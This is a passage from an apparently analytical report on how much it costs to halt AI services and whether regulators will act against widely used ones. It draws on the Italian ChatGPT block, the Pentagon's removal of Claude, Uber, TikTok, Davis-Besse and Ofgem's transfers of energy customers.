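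Programmers also had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology and stayed available throughout. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's chatbot Bard as another alternative, but Bertomeu and colleagues report that Bard did not reach Europe until July. The block therefore shows the effect of losing one popular product while a closely related one kept working. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few businesses had rebuilt their work around it. A similar block today would probably cost more.

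Bertomeu and colleagues found that, over the four weeks, shares in Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could help with, such as information and professional services firms, lost about 9 per cent of their value compared with shares in similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Smaller and newer companies lost more.

A 9 per cent fall in value is far too large to be the cost of a month without a chatbot. A company worth 15 years of its profits would have had to lose about 16 months of profit because of a four-week block. Investors were probably reacting to the prospect of stricter regulation in Italy, which would also explain why the shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. The Italian market as a whole did not fall significantly.

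*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, a later paper by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, measures lost work in finance more directly. It compares financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies. During the block, the analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign analysts, and their reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text.

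### Outages and investors

AI services also stop by accident. These outages usually last hours, which is too short for most customers to replace the service, so they show what customers lose before they can switch.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors relied on it, in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*. According to Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, they found eight major outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell by roughly 10 per cent of its average level. The fall began about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had just published news, and larger among professional investors than among private ones.

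*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found a similar but smaller effect among private investors, whose trading volume fell by 5.6 per cent and number of trades by 6.3 per cent. The result held after excluding outages shorter than 30 minutes and days with company news.

ChatGPT outages happen at more or less random times, so the drop in trading during them is good evidence that investors were using it. We can't infer much from that drop about what a halt would cost, because investors can trade a few hours later and some of the missed trades would have lost money. A halt lasting weeks would also give investors time to move to another model.

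In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that hedge funds that had adopted generative AI earned 3 to 5 per cent a year more than those that had not, after allowing for market conditions. They used ChatGPT outages to check that AI was the cause. For a fund managing £1 billion, that is £30 million to £50 million a year, or £120,000 to £200,000 per trading day, which gives a rough figure for the cost of a halt. Such a fund would belong with the last ten customers in the worked example, at least for its daily loss.

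The estimate is a maximum because it assumes that the fund would lose its whole advantage along with the model. The researchers attribute part of that advantage to the funds' specialist AI staff, who would remain and could set up another model. If that took a day, the fund would lose at most £200,000. Investment companies other than hedge funds gained nothing significant from AI, so on this measure a halt would cost them little.

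An outage can also take down several services at once. Oh and colleagues note that in November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, interrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. A hospital that pays for two AI suppliers as a precaution could lose both if they rely on the same intermediary.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, spent much of 2026 replacing Anthropic's Claude. In late 2024, Anthropic had become the first AI company to clear the department's security checks for classified networks. When the removal began, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Staff used it mainly to summarise large volumes of intelligence. It also worked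 inside the Maven Smart System, a platform from the defence technology company Palantir that the military uses to organise intelligence and choose targets, but it could not fire weapons itself.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had previously used for companies linked to foreign adversaries.

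According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, a memo dated 6 March gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had the same time to stop using them on defence work. Only the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant exemptions, and she would consider them only for critical work directly supporting national security operations "where no viable alternative exists". The unit also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

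Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said most suppliers would find it very hard to certify that nothing from Anthropic remained in their supply chain, and he expected "a flurry of waiver requests" (Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* (2026)).

### Why the replacement took months

Changing the model itself was quick. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to take one model out and install another. The rest of the work was slower:

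- **Security approval.** A new model has to pass reviews before it can touch a classified system. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a new system in place of an old one could take 12 to 18 months.
- **Rebuilding software.** Maven contained many prompts and automated sequences of tasks that people had built with Claude Code. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the platform.
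- **Retraining people.** Users had learned which of Claude's answers needed a second look. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

Some staff also resisted the change, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. One contractor thought Claude was the best model and said Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. Developers did not want to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. A Pentagon technologist described some staff as "slow-rolling" the change. Others obeyed because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this", and went back to doing some searches by hand in Excel.

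Some customers delayed because they thought the order might not last. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly in the hope that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. This was reasonable, because if rebuilding a system costs $2 million and there is an even chance that the order will be withdrawn, starting at once risks wasting that money. But customers who wait take longer to replace the service and will lose more if the halt goes ahead.

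The Pentagon found replacement suppliers faster than it could move its software to them. *Pentagon strikes AI deals with 7 tech giants* (Geo News, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, and that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, that Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He called relying on a single model a mistake and said Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude.

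Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. This comparison does not measure the daily loss or show that Claude is 12 times better than its replacements. The official was complaining that the department's general AI platform did not let staff build agents or connect the AI to their inboxes, and these limits would have slowed Claude too.

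### Still in use after the deadline

The department missed its deadline by about a month. On 5 October it told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". People familiar with the matter said staff had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence work and operations against Iran, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. They described Maven as one of the main ways staff had used Claude, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that Maven had moved months earlier. Michael had an interest in making the move look smooth, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors who may have wanted Claude to stay.

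Even the October statement may have been too sweeping. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael was asked on CNBC on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all. He answered "Not for sort of war activities", nor for supply chain work or the uses that Anthropic refuses, which did not rule out other uses.

The courts added to the uncertainty. The government had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one designation was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). The Pentagon needed only one designation to survive (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply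 Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The judges were worried about a halt by the provider, but a halt ordered by a regulator would also leave the customer without the service.

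### What the case shows about substitution time

The Pentagon took 213 days from the memo to the October statement. That is close to the 180 days for the last ten customers in the worked example, and much longer than the 20-day halt. If Claude had stopped working on classified networks on the first day of the Iran war, analysts would have had no other language model there and would have worked by hand. Nobody has estimated the daily cost of that, and a sum in pounds would not capture the risk to soldiers and civilians.

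The 213 days probably overstate how long an emergency replacement would take. The department could keep using Claude while it moved, so it had little reason to hurry, and some staff were deliberately slow. Without Claude, officials might have approved another model in weeks, accepted less testing and done without some of the tools that staff had built. About 90 per cent of the work had moved after 188 days, and the hardest tenth delayed the finish, much as the last ten customers account for most of the loss in the example.

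The Pentagon was also acting as a buyer rather than a regulator when it ordered the removal. It was deciding what its own staff and suppliers could use, and shops and hospitals kept their access to Claude. It could discipline employees who refused, pay for replacements and grant exemptions to its own units. A regulator who halts a model for everyone has none of these advantages, because she does not employ the customers and may not know who they are. The removal took seven months even though the Pentagon had far more money than most customers.

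Its obstacles were unusual too. Few organisations run classified networks or need a security review of many months before they can install a program. A shop that uses a model to write product descriptions could change supplier in an afternoon, as could many of the people who lost Claude Fable 5 three days after its release in June. The hospital would fall somewhere in between. It has no military secrets, but it would have to connect a new model to its calendar and check that the model does not double-book patients or repeat the leak.

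## Whether a regulator will use its power once many people depend on the service

The official on duty hesitates to halt the hospital's leaking model because she does not know how many other hospitals would lose their bookings. If a hundred hospitals are enough to make her hesitate, a provider that serves a thousand has little to fear from her. On this view, a regulator's threat weakens as a service grows, so a company can protect itself from the regulator by growing quickly.

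### The argument and its numbers

The argument runs as follows:

1. The more people use a service, the more it costs to stop it.
2. Officials attract more blame for disruption that everyone can see than for harm that might never have happened.
3. Companies know this.
4. A threat to stop a service therefore loses force as the service grows, and a company gains by growing fast.

Suppose each 1,000 users add £1 million to the cost of stopping a service, and a fault in it has a one-in-ten chance of causing £500 million of harm. The expected harm is £50 million. A regulator who gives equal weight to the cost and the expected harm will stop the service only if it has fewer than 50,000 users.

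Suppose the company could repair the fault for £30 million. With 40,000 users, it would make the repair because it has to take the threat of a stop seriously. With 60,000 users, it knows that a stop would cost £60 million to prevent £50 million of harm, so it can ignore the threat and keep its £30 million. It would therefore gain by spending anything less than £30 million on discounts that brought in the extra 20,000 customers before the regulator noticed the fault.

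Fear of blame lowers the threshold further. If the regulator halts the service at 40,000 users, everyone sees the £40 million of disruption but not the harm she prevented. If she leaves it running, nine times out of ten no harm occurs. An official who therefore counts disruption double will act only if the service has fewer than 25,000 users.

The example assumes that every user loses the same amount, and it holds the harm at £50 million however large the service becomes, which is true of only some faults. A model that gives wrong drug doses hurts more patients as more hospitals use it. If each 1,000 users added £1.5 million to the expected harm, stopping the service would be worthwhile at any size. But if a model could help one attacker disable a power grid, the damage would be much the same however many other people used it. The argument therefore applies best to dangers that come from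 a few users or from the model itself.

The claim about blame is plausible but not always true. Critics have long complained that drug regulators have the opposite bias, because the public can see who was hurt by a harmful drug but can't identify the patients who died waiting for a good one. Officials seem to fear whichever harm the public will notice, which for an AI service that has not yet hurt anyone is the disruption from shutting it down.

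### Why a promise to act is hard to keep

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A policy that is best when a government announces it may no longer be best when the government has to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there, and might announce that it will never pay for flood protection. But once people have built there, building dams is better than letting the houses flood. People can foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government builds the dams.

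The hospital that closed its telephone desk is like a family that built on a flood plain. Its choice made a shutdown more disruptive, but it had less reason to fear one because so many others had made the same choice.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that officials will choose in the same way later. They show mathematically that an official who chooses this way ignores how people's expectations of her choice affected what they did beforehand. This is harmless only if those expectations don't affect people's earlier decisions, or if those decisions don't affect how good the outcome is. Neither condition holds for hospitals deciding whether to keep a fallback.

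In the numerical example, a regulator who could bind herself to stop any faulty service, whatever its size, would do better than one who decided each case as it arose. The company with 60,000 users would believe her and spend £30 million on the repair, avoiding £50 million of expected harm and leaving society £20 million better off. But if the company didn't make the repair, she would have to cause £60 million of disruption to prevent £50 million of harm, and she would want to break her promise. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, a short guide to the theory, explains that the public may dismiss such promises as "cheap talk" unless a binding rule holds officials to them.

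Governments do keep some promises of this kind, including patents. Once an invention exists, the public would benefit if the government cancelled the patent and let other firms copy it. Kydland and Prescott note that few people would take this idea seriously, and policy debates are about how long patents should last. But a patent is easier to enforce than a promise to issue stop orders, because an inventor who loses a patent knows it and can sue, while the people a stop order would have protected usually don't know it.

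### Growing too big to ban

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes companies that make changing the law part of their business plan. Some enter a market while their legal position is doubtful, grow "too big to ban" before regulators respond, and then ask their users to defend them. Uber sometimes cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to travel. Yishan Wong, an investor who used to run Reddit, predicted that Airbnb could become a viable business worldwide before governments could agree on rules for it and enforce them.

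When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its users the contact details of the official involved. Hundreds emailed him within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers. In New York, where the mayor wanted to limit Uber's growth, the company added a button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait under his plan. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

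These cases are good evidence that companies use the strategy, but weaker evidence of how often it works, because Barry and Pollman mostly chose companies that had succeeded. The failures they mention include Napster, a music-sharing service with tens of millions of users that went bankrupt after a court order, and a group that spent over $20 million on a losing campaign to legalise marijuana in Ohio. New York did cap the number of ride-hailing vehicles in 2018, when Uber was larger than it had been during the fight over the button.

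### Uber in London

Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's taxis and minicabs, refused to renew Uber's licence on 22 September 2017 because it did not consider the company "fit and proper" to hold one (Ames, 2017, *Uber's licence renewal refused by Transport for London*). Uber appealed three weeks later, and its 40,000 London drivers could keep working until the appeals ended (Fortune, 2017).

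Under the *Private Hire Vehicles (London) Act 1998*, a licensing decision that would make a lawful business unlawful has no effect until the time for appealing has passed or the appeal is over. A firm with one car would have had the same protection as Uber.

By the time a court heard the appeal in June 2018, TfL thought Uber had dealt with its main concerns. The Chief Magistrate gave the company a 15-month licence but criticised its previous managers for an attitude of "grow the business come what may". Fortune (2018) reported that Uber had more than 3.6 million regular users in London.

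TfL refused Uber a licence for the second time on 25 November 2019. A change to Uber's systems had let people put their own photographs on other drivers' accounts and pick up passengers as though they were the booked driver. TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019) notes that all these journeys were uninsured and that TfL had previously revoked the licence of one of the drivers. According to Westminster Magistrates' Court's *Uber London Limited v Transport for London* (2020), 24 people had made 14,788 of these trips. Uber appealed again and won an 18-month licence in September 2020. It carried passengers during both appeals, for a total of about nineteen months after TfL had found it unfit.

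The judge allowed Uber's appeal in 2020 because the company had improved, and his judgment offers little evidence that its size saved it. He noted that Uber had 45,000 drivers and 3 million customers, but concluded that this scale brought greater risk and needed stronger safeguards. Uber's breaches of the rules had fallen from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to 4 in the second quarter of 2020, and two consultancies had found its systems adequate. TfL's threat therefore changed how Uber behaved, even though it never took a car off the road. The Mayor of London (2018) had already claimed after the first appeal that the refusal had forced Uber to overhaul how it operated.

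TfL might have been able to act faster. The 1998 Act lets it suspend or revoke a licence immediately in the interests of public safety, and Uber still held a two-month licence when TfL found that the fraud had endangered passengers. TfL acknowledged Uber's fixes and may have thought they had removed the immediate danger. It may also have been reluctant to leave 3 million people without the service.

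In a later case, TfL openly argued that a service should keep running because people depended on it. According to a judgment published by The National Archives, UTAG, a taxi trade group, asked a court to cancel the licence of Free Now, another ride-hailing app. TfL supported Free Now. They argued that even if the licence was unlawful, the court should only declare the law and leave the licence in place, because so many drivers depended on such apps for their living.

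### TikTok in the United States

In 2024, Congress passed a law barring app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, gave up control of the app's American business. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). President Biden, who was leaving office on the 20th, said he would not enforce the deadline, according to *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment* (Fitzhenry, 2025).

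TikTok went offline on a Saturday night and came back about 14 hours later, after Donald Trump, the incoming president, promised to pause the ban (Allyn and Kim, 2025, *TikTok is back online in the U.S.*). On his first day in office, Trump told the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days. The stated aim was to avoid "an abrupt shutdown of a communications platform used by millions of Americans" (White House, *Application of Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok*). The last of four later orders, the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, approved a plan for a sale and cited creators who relied on the app for their living and businesses that relied on it for advertising.

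TikTok is the clearest case of a government sparing a service because many people used it, since the President gave that as his reason. He also had other reasons, since a delay gave him time to negotiate and he could take credit for a rescue. After the deal closed in January 2026, the President, who had vowed in his first term to ban TikTok, wrote that he was "so happy to have helped in saving TikTok" (Duffy, 2026, *The deal to secure TikTok’s future in the US has finally closed*).

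Delay probably made a ban even harder. TikTok had 170 million American users according to the January 2025 order and more than 200 million a year later according to Duffy, though the two figures may not count users the same way.

The threat still had some effect. ByteDance gave up most of the American business and kept 19.9 per cent, just under the legal maximum of 20 per cent. It is doubtful whether the deal complies with the law. According to CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban*, the law forbids the new owners to cooperate with ByteDance on the algorithm that recommends videos or on sharing data, but lets the President decide whether a sale qualifies. ByteDance's global company still manages advertising and shopping on the American app. In August 2026 the government lifted its ban on TikTok on official devices, citing the new owners, according to PYMNTS's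 *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership* (2026).

### The Davis-Besse reactor

American regulators hesitated to close a nuclear reactor even though a reactor's operator cannot rally millions of users. In August 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked operators of certain reactors to inspect the nozzles on top of the reactor vessel for cracks by the end of the year. By late autumn only Davis-Besse, in Ohio, and one other plant had not done so, according to Ideastream (2002), an Ohio public broadcaster.

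Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant by 31 December 2001. The owner, FirstEnergy, objected that the reactor could run safely until its refuelling stop at the end of March. The NRC shelved the order and settled for 16 February 2002, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. After the shutdown, inspectors found that boric acid leaking through cracks had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, called it the industry's most serious safety issue since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

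The NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal investigator, concluded that staff had allowed the delay of about six weeks largely because they worried about the cost of a shutdown to the owner, ENR reports. The commissioners unanimously rejected most of his report. In their reply, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) wrote that one of the five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". An NRC official told Ideastream that the December deadline was a request, not a legal requirement.

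If the Inspector General was right, officials can hesitate to act because of one company's finances, even without pressure from angry customers. Davis-Besse's customers could get electricity from other plants. The case therefore supports the claim that officials give too much weight to costs they can see, but it has little to do with growth in the number of customers. It is also famous because the delay ended badly, and delays that turn out to be harmless rarely get investigated.

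People may fail to stop something even when stopping it is easy and does almost no harm. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. Many may have assumed that pressing the button was somebody else's job, and the provider, reseller and regulator of an AI model could make the same assumption about shutting it down.

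### The drilling moratorium of 2010

The US government hesitated much less after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing eleven workers and starting an oil leak that lasted until July. In late May the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months and suspended work on 33 wells, although the order threatened thousands of jobs in states whose economies depended partly on oil.

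Companies that supplied the rigs with vessels and other services sued. On 22 June a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the moratorium because the department had not justified stopping every rig after a disaster on one. On 12 July the department issued a new moratorium, which defined the affected rigs by their safety equipment instead of water depth. It lifted the second moratorium in October, seven weeks early.

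The government could have used the court's decision as an excuse to give up. It persisted, probably because oil was still pouring into the sea on live television, and in those weeks letting drilling resume looked worse than stopping it. A disaster like this can reverse the pattern of blame that the argument depends on, but a stop that becomes politically possible this way comes too late to prevent the harm that prompted it.

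### Services that governments stopped anyway

Governments have also abruptly stopped services with millions of users. In June 2020 India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, two weeks after a border clash with China killed 20 Indian soldiers. TikTok had about 200 million users in India, more than it had in the United States in January 2025, and it never returned. In August 2024 a Brazilian supreme court judge ordered network operators to block X, formerly Twitter, which had roughly 20 million users there. X came back in October, after the company obeyed the court's orders.

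| Case | Who depended on it | What had already happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 2001 | Power customers with other suppliers | Similar reactors had cracks | Shutdown delayed about six weeks |
| Gulf drilling, 2010 | 33 wells and the firms serving them | An explosion killed 11 people | Stopped until October |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Airlines flying about 390 aircraft | Two crashes killed 346 people | Stopped for 20 months in the US |
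| Uber in London, 2019 | 3 million customers | Impostors drove 14,788 trips | Never stopped |
| Wirecard's UK arm, 2020 | Hundreds of thousands of cardholders | €1.9 billion was missing at the parent | Stopped for more than three days |
| TikTok in India, 2020 | About 200 million users | A border clash killed 20 soldiers | Stopped for good |
| TikTok in the US, 2025 | 170 million users | Officials feared Chinese influence | Offline for 14 hours |
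| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Customers of three days' standing | Researchers got round a safeguard | Stopped for 18 days |

The number of users does not explain these results. India stopped the same app that the United States spared, even though the app had more users in India. In most of the cases where a government acted firmly, people had died or money had disappeared. Fable was an exception, but its customers had hardly begun to rely on it. Eight well-known cases are too few to establish a rule, and governments probably let many faults pass that the public never heard about.

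India's government could also expect the public to blame China for the loss of TikTok. An American president who let the app shut down would have taken the blame himself, particularly after promising to save it. Indian users also had an alternative, because Instagram launched a rival short-video feature there within weeks. A regulator who halts an AI service that only one domestic company offers, before anyone has been hurt, has neither advantage.

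### Triggers that need no decision

A law can specify in advance when a service must shut down, so that a shutdown doesn't depend on an official having the courage to order it. A British rule, for example, forbids running a nuclear plant without its safety devices, and an AI law could likewise forbid running a model without its filters.

The TikTok ban began automatically on a fixed date, and the President was able to suspend it the next day because only the Attorney General could enforce it. He told the Attorney General to assure companies that they faced no penalties for serving TikTok in the meantime. Apple and Google did not immediately trust this promise and kept the app out of their stores, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Issues Executive Order to Buy Time on TikTok Ban*. An automatic stop is therefore harder to suspend if companies fear being punished later, and harder still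 if the law lets states or injured people sue.

An automatic trigger will sometimes shut down a service by mistake. Suppose a dangerous fault appears in one month in a hundred, and an automatic monitor detects 95 per cent of faults but also raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of healthy months. Over 1,000 months, it would stop the service about ten times because of a real fault and about twenty times because of a false alarm. If the service had 100,000 users, each mistaken stop would cost £100 million at the rate used earlier. Having a person confirm each alarm would prevent most of these mistakes, but it would also return the decision to an official who may not want to make it.

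### Limits on growth

In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, people build houses because they expect the government to provide flood protection once the houses are there. A law against building there would have kept the plain empty. A cap on users, like those in financial sandboxes, has the same purpose, since it keeps a service small enough for the regulator's threat to shut it down to remain believable.

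Caps deprive people of a service they want. If each user gains £200 a year from the service in the numerical example, limiting it to 50,000 users when a million want it costs the other 950,000 people £190 million a year. Making the company repair its fault is worth £20 million, the expected harm minus the cost of the repair. A permanent cap therefore does far more harm than good. A cap that lasts one month, while the company finds and repairs the fault, costs about £16 million and is just worthwhile.

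Caps also make unnecessary stops more likely, because a stop that disrupts fewer people needs less evidence to justify it. With 50,000 users, the regulator should act on a one in ten chance of £500 million of harm. With 5,000 users, a one in 100 chance is enough, so 99 of every 100 services stopped on that evidence would have done no harm. Each stop would affect few people, but the company might not survive many interruptions.

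Officials who are afraid to stop a service may also be afraid to cap it, as happened in 2015 when New York City dropped its plan to limit the growth of Uber and similar car services. A cap on an AI provider would be harder to define than a cap on cars, because a hospital counts as one customer but may use the service to book scans for 200,000 patients.

### Giving the decision to someone else

The power to stop a service could belong to a body that does not have to answer to the public for the disruption, such as a court or an independent agency. The Brazilian judge who suspended X did not need its users' votes. But officials who are independent of voters can still sympathise with a company they supervise every day. The NRC was an independent agency, and its own Inspector General thought it had been too lenient with Davis-Besse.

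A regulator held accountable only for the dangers it missed would make the opposite mistake. In the numerical example, it would stop a service with 500,000 users, causing £500 million of disruption to prevent £50 million of harm. As written, the AI Kill Switch Act encourages this mistake, because its emergency clause does not require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider customers. But the Secretary serves at the pleasure of a president who would share the blame for the disruption, and the TikTok orders show how a president might respond.

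A less drastic change would be to require a regulator to publish its reasons whenever senior officials overrule a recommendation to stop a service. NRC staff had drafted a shutdown order for Davis-Besse, and their managers shelved it without the public knowing. Under a publication rule, senior officials could no longer assume that nobody would blame them for doing nothing. Immediate publication, though, could lead customers of a payment firm to rush to withdraw their money, or alert attackers to a weakness in a model before the provider had repaired it. Publishing the reasons after a few months would avoid most of that, and officials would still know when they made the decision that their names would come out.

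All of these remedies are meant to make officials accept the cost of a stop. Reducing that cost would also make the threat more credible. If better fallbacks for customers cut the cost of a stop from £1 million to £100,000 per 1,000 users, the regulator in the example could credibly threaten a service with up to 500,000 users.

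## Ways to stop a service without cutting customers off

A company can go out of business without its customers losing service. Ofgem, which regulates energy companies in Great Britain, arranges this when a supplier fails, and central banks try to do the same when a bank fails. Similar arrangements for AI would make a shutdown much less harmful to customers.

### Moving energy customers to another supplier

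British households buy gas and electricity from retail suppliers, which buy energy wholesale and bill customers for it. Other companies run the pipes and cables, so if a supplier fails, energy still reaches its customers' homes. Ofgem, the regulator, only has to settle who will buy the energy for them and bill them. If nobody buys the failed business, Ofgem can appoint an existing supplier as the "supplier of last resort" to take over all the customers.

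Avro Energy had about 580,000 customers when it failed in September 2021. Ofgem moved them in four days:

1. Avro stopped trading on Wednesday 22 September, according to Ofgem's *Avro Energy Limited*.
2. On Thursday, Ofgem asked the High Court to declare that Avro could not pay its debts, which is one of the grounds for revoking a licence at 24 hours' notice.
3. The court made the declaration on Friday, and Ofgem served Ofgem's *Notice of Revocation and Reasons for Decision* (2021) on the company the same day.
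4. Rival suppliers competed to take the customers.
5. At one minute past midnight on Sunday, Avro lost its licence and Octopus Energy took over. It honoured the money that customers had in credit with Avro, as Ofgem (2021) had promised.

Much of this speed comes from rules that existed before Avro failed. Under Ofgem's *Guidance on supplier of last resort and energy supply company administration orders* (2016), rivals usually get four to six hours to explain how they would buy the extra energy, handle the calls and look after people with prepayment meters. The old licence ends when the new appointment begins, so customers always have a supplier. If nobody suitable volunteers, Ofgem can order a supplier to take the customers, as long as this would not significantly harm its ability to serve its existing ones. The order lasts six months at most, and customers can leave at any time without a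 fee.

The system was tested when wholesale gas prices rose nearly six-fold during 2021. Between July 2021 and May 2022, 29 suppliers failed, according to *The energy supplier market* (2022), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office. The energy regulator, Ofgem, moved nearly 2.4 million customers of 28 of them to ten other suppliers without interrupting their supply. The known exceptions were fewer than 100 households with prepayment meters, who told the charity Citizens Advice that they had lost power or gas before the new supplier took over.

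Customers still paid for the move. Citizens Advice estimated that the average customer's bill rose by £30 a month until their old contract would have ended. Some people lost their arrangements to pay off debts in instalments. Ofgem put the total cost at £2.7 billion and spread it over everyone's bills, which came to about £94 per customer across the country.

That is more than £1,100 for each customer moved, and most of it went on replacing what their old supplier had promised them. About £2 billion paid for energy that cost more than the new suppliers could charge under a national price cap. The extra operating costs of taking on the customers came to only £44 million, or about £18 each. Replacing an AI service might likewise cost far more than moving its customers if the only spare model cost three times as much to run.

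Bulb, an energy supplier with 1.6 million customers, was too large for this method. In November 2021 a court put it into special administration, in which an administrator runs a failed company, with government money if necessary, until somebody buys it or takes on its customers. A November 2022 forecast put the gross cost to taxpayers at £6.5 billion. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* later put it at £3.02 billion and attributed the drop mainly to falling energy prices. Octopus Energy bought Bulb and agreed to repay about £3 billion, according to the BBC's *Octopus to repay £3bn to taxpayers for Bulb rescue*. Octopus made the last payment in September 2024 and puts the government's profit at £1.5 billion. The rescue could have lost billions if energy prices had risen.

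A safety net can also encourage risky companies. Before 2019, Ofgem did little to check applicants' finances and never formally refused a supply licence. Many new suppliers ran on little cash, and when they failed, other customers covered the cost through their bills. Some failed suppliers had contracts to buy energy cheaply, but these went to their creditors, while the suppliers that took on their customers bought energy at crisis prices. In August 2025, Ofgem made failed suppliers liable for the cost of moving their customers, if they have anything left to pay with (Ofgem, 2025). The cost of failures on an average annual bill fell from about £64 in 2022/23 to nothing, according to Ofgem's *Powering Trust* (2025).

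The rescues also left the market more concentrated. British Gas, Octopus and Shell took three quarters of the customers that Ofgem moved, and Octopus then bought Bulb. This made the surviving suppliers larger, and therefore harder to replace if one fails.

### Selling a bank over a weekend

A failing bank leaves a regulator less time, because its customers can withdraw their money within hours. The Bank of England deals with failing banks through a process called resolution. The Bank of England's *Planning to fail* explains that resolution is meant to preserve a bank's critical functions, even though the bank itself has failed. The Bank plans for three methods:

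- **Bail-in:** it wipes out or reduces the shareholders' stake and turns the bank's bonds into new shares, so that investors cover the losses and the bank stays open.
- **Transfer:** it moves the business to a buyer, or to a temporary "bridge bank" that it controls until it finds one.
- **Insolvency:** the bank closes and a compensation scheme repays insured depositors.

Under the Bank of England's *Operational guide to transfer resolution* (2026), a transfer needs no consent from the failed bank, its shareholders or its customers.

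In March 2023, the Bank used a transfer for the British subsidiary of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies. Customers withdrew £2.9 billion, 30 per cent of the subsidiary's deposits, in one day (Cull, 2026, *Being ready for cross-border resolution*). On the afternoon of Friday 10 March, US authorities told the Bank that they were closing the parent. The subsidiary could not continue alone because it ran on the parent's technology.

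The Bank first announced plans to put the subsidiary into insolvency. Depositors would have received up to £85,000 each within seven days, but that would have covered only £306 million of the £6.7 billion they held. Many depositors were young companies that needed the money to keep operating. By Saturday evening a sale looked possible. The Bank wrote off the investors' capital and sold the subsidiary to HSBC for £1, completing the sale by 7am on Monday. Customers kept their accounts, partly because US authorities had helped to keep the parent's systems available.

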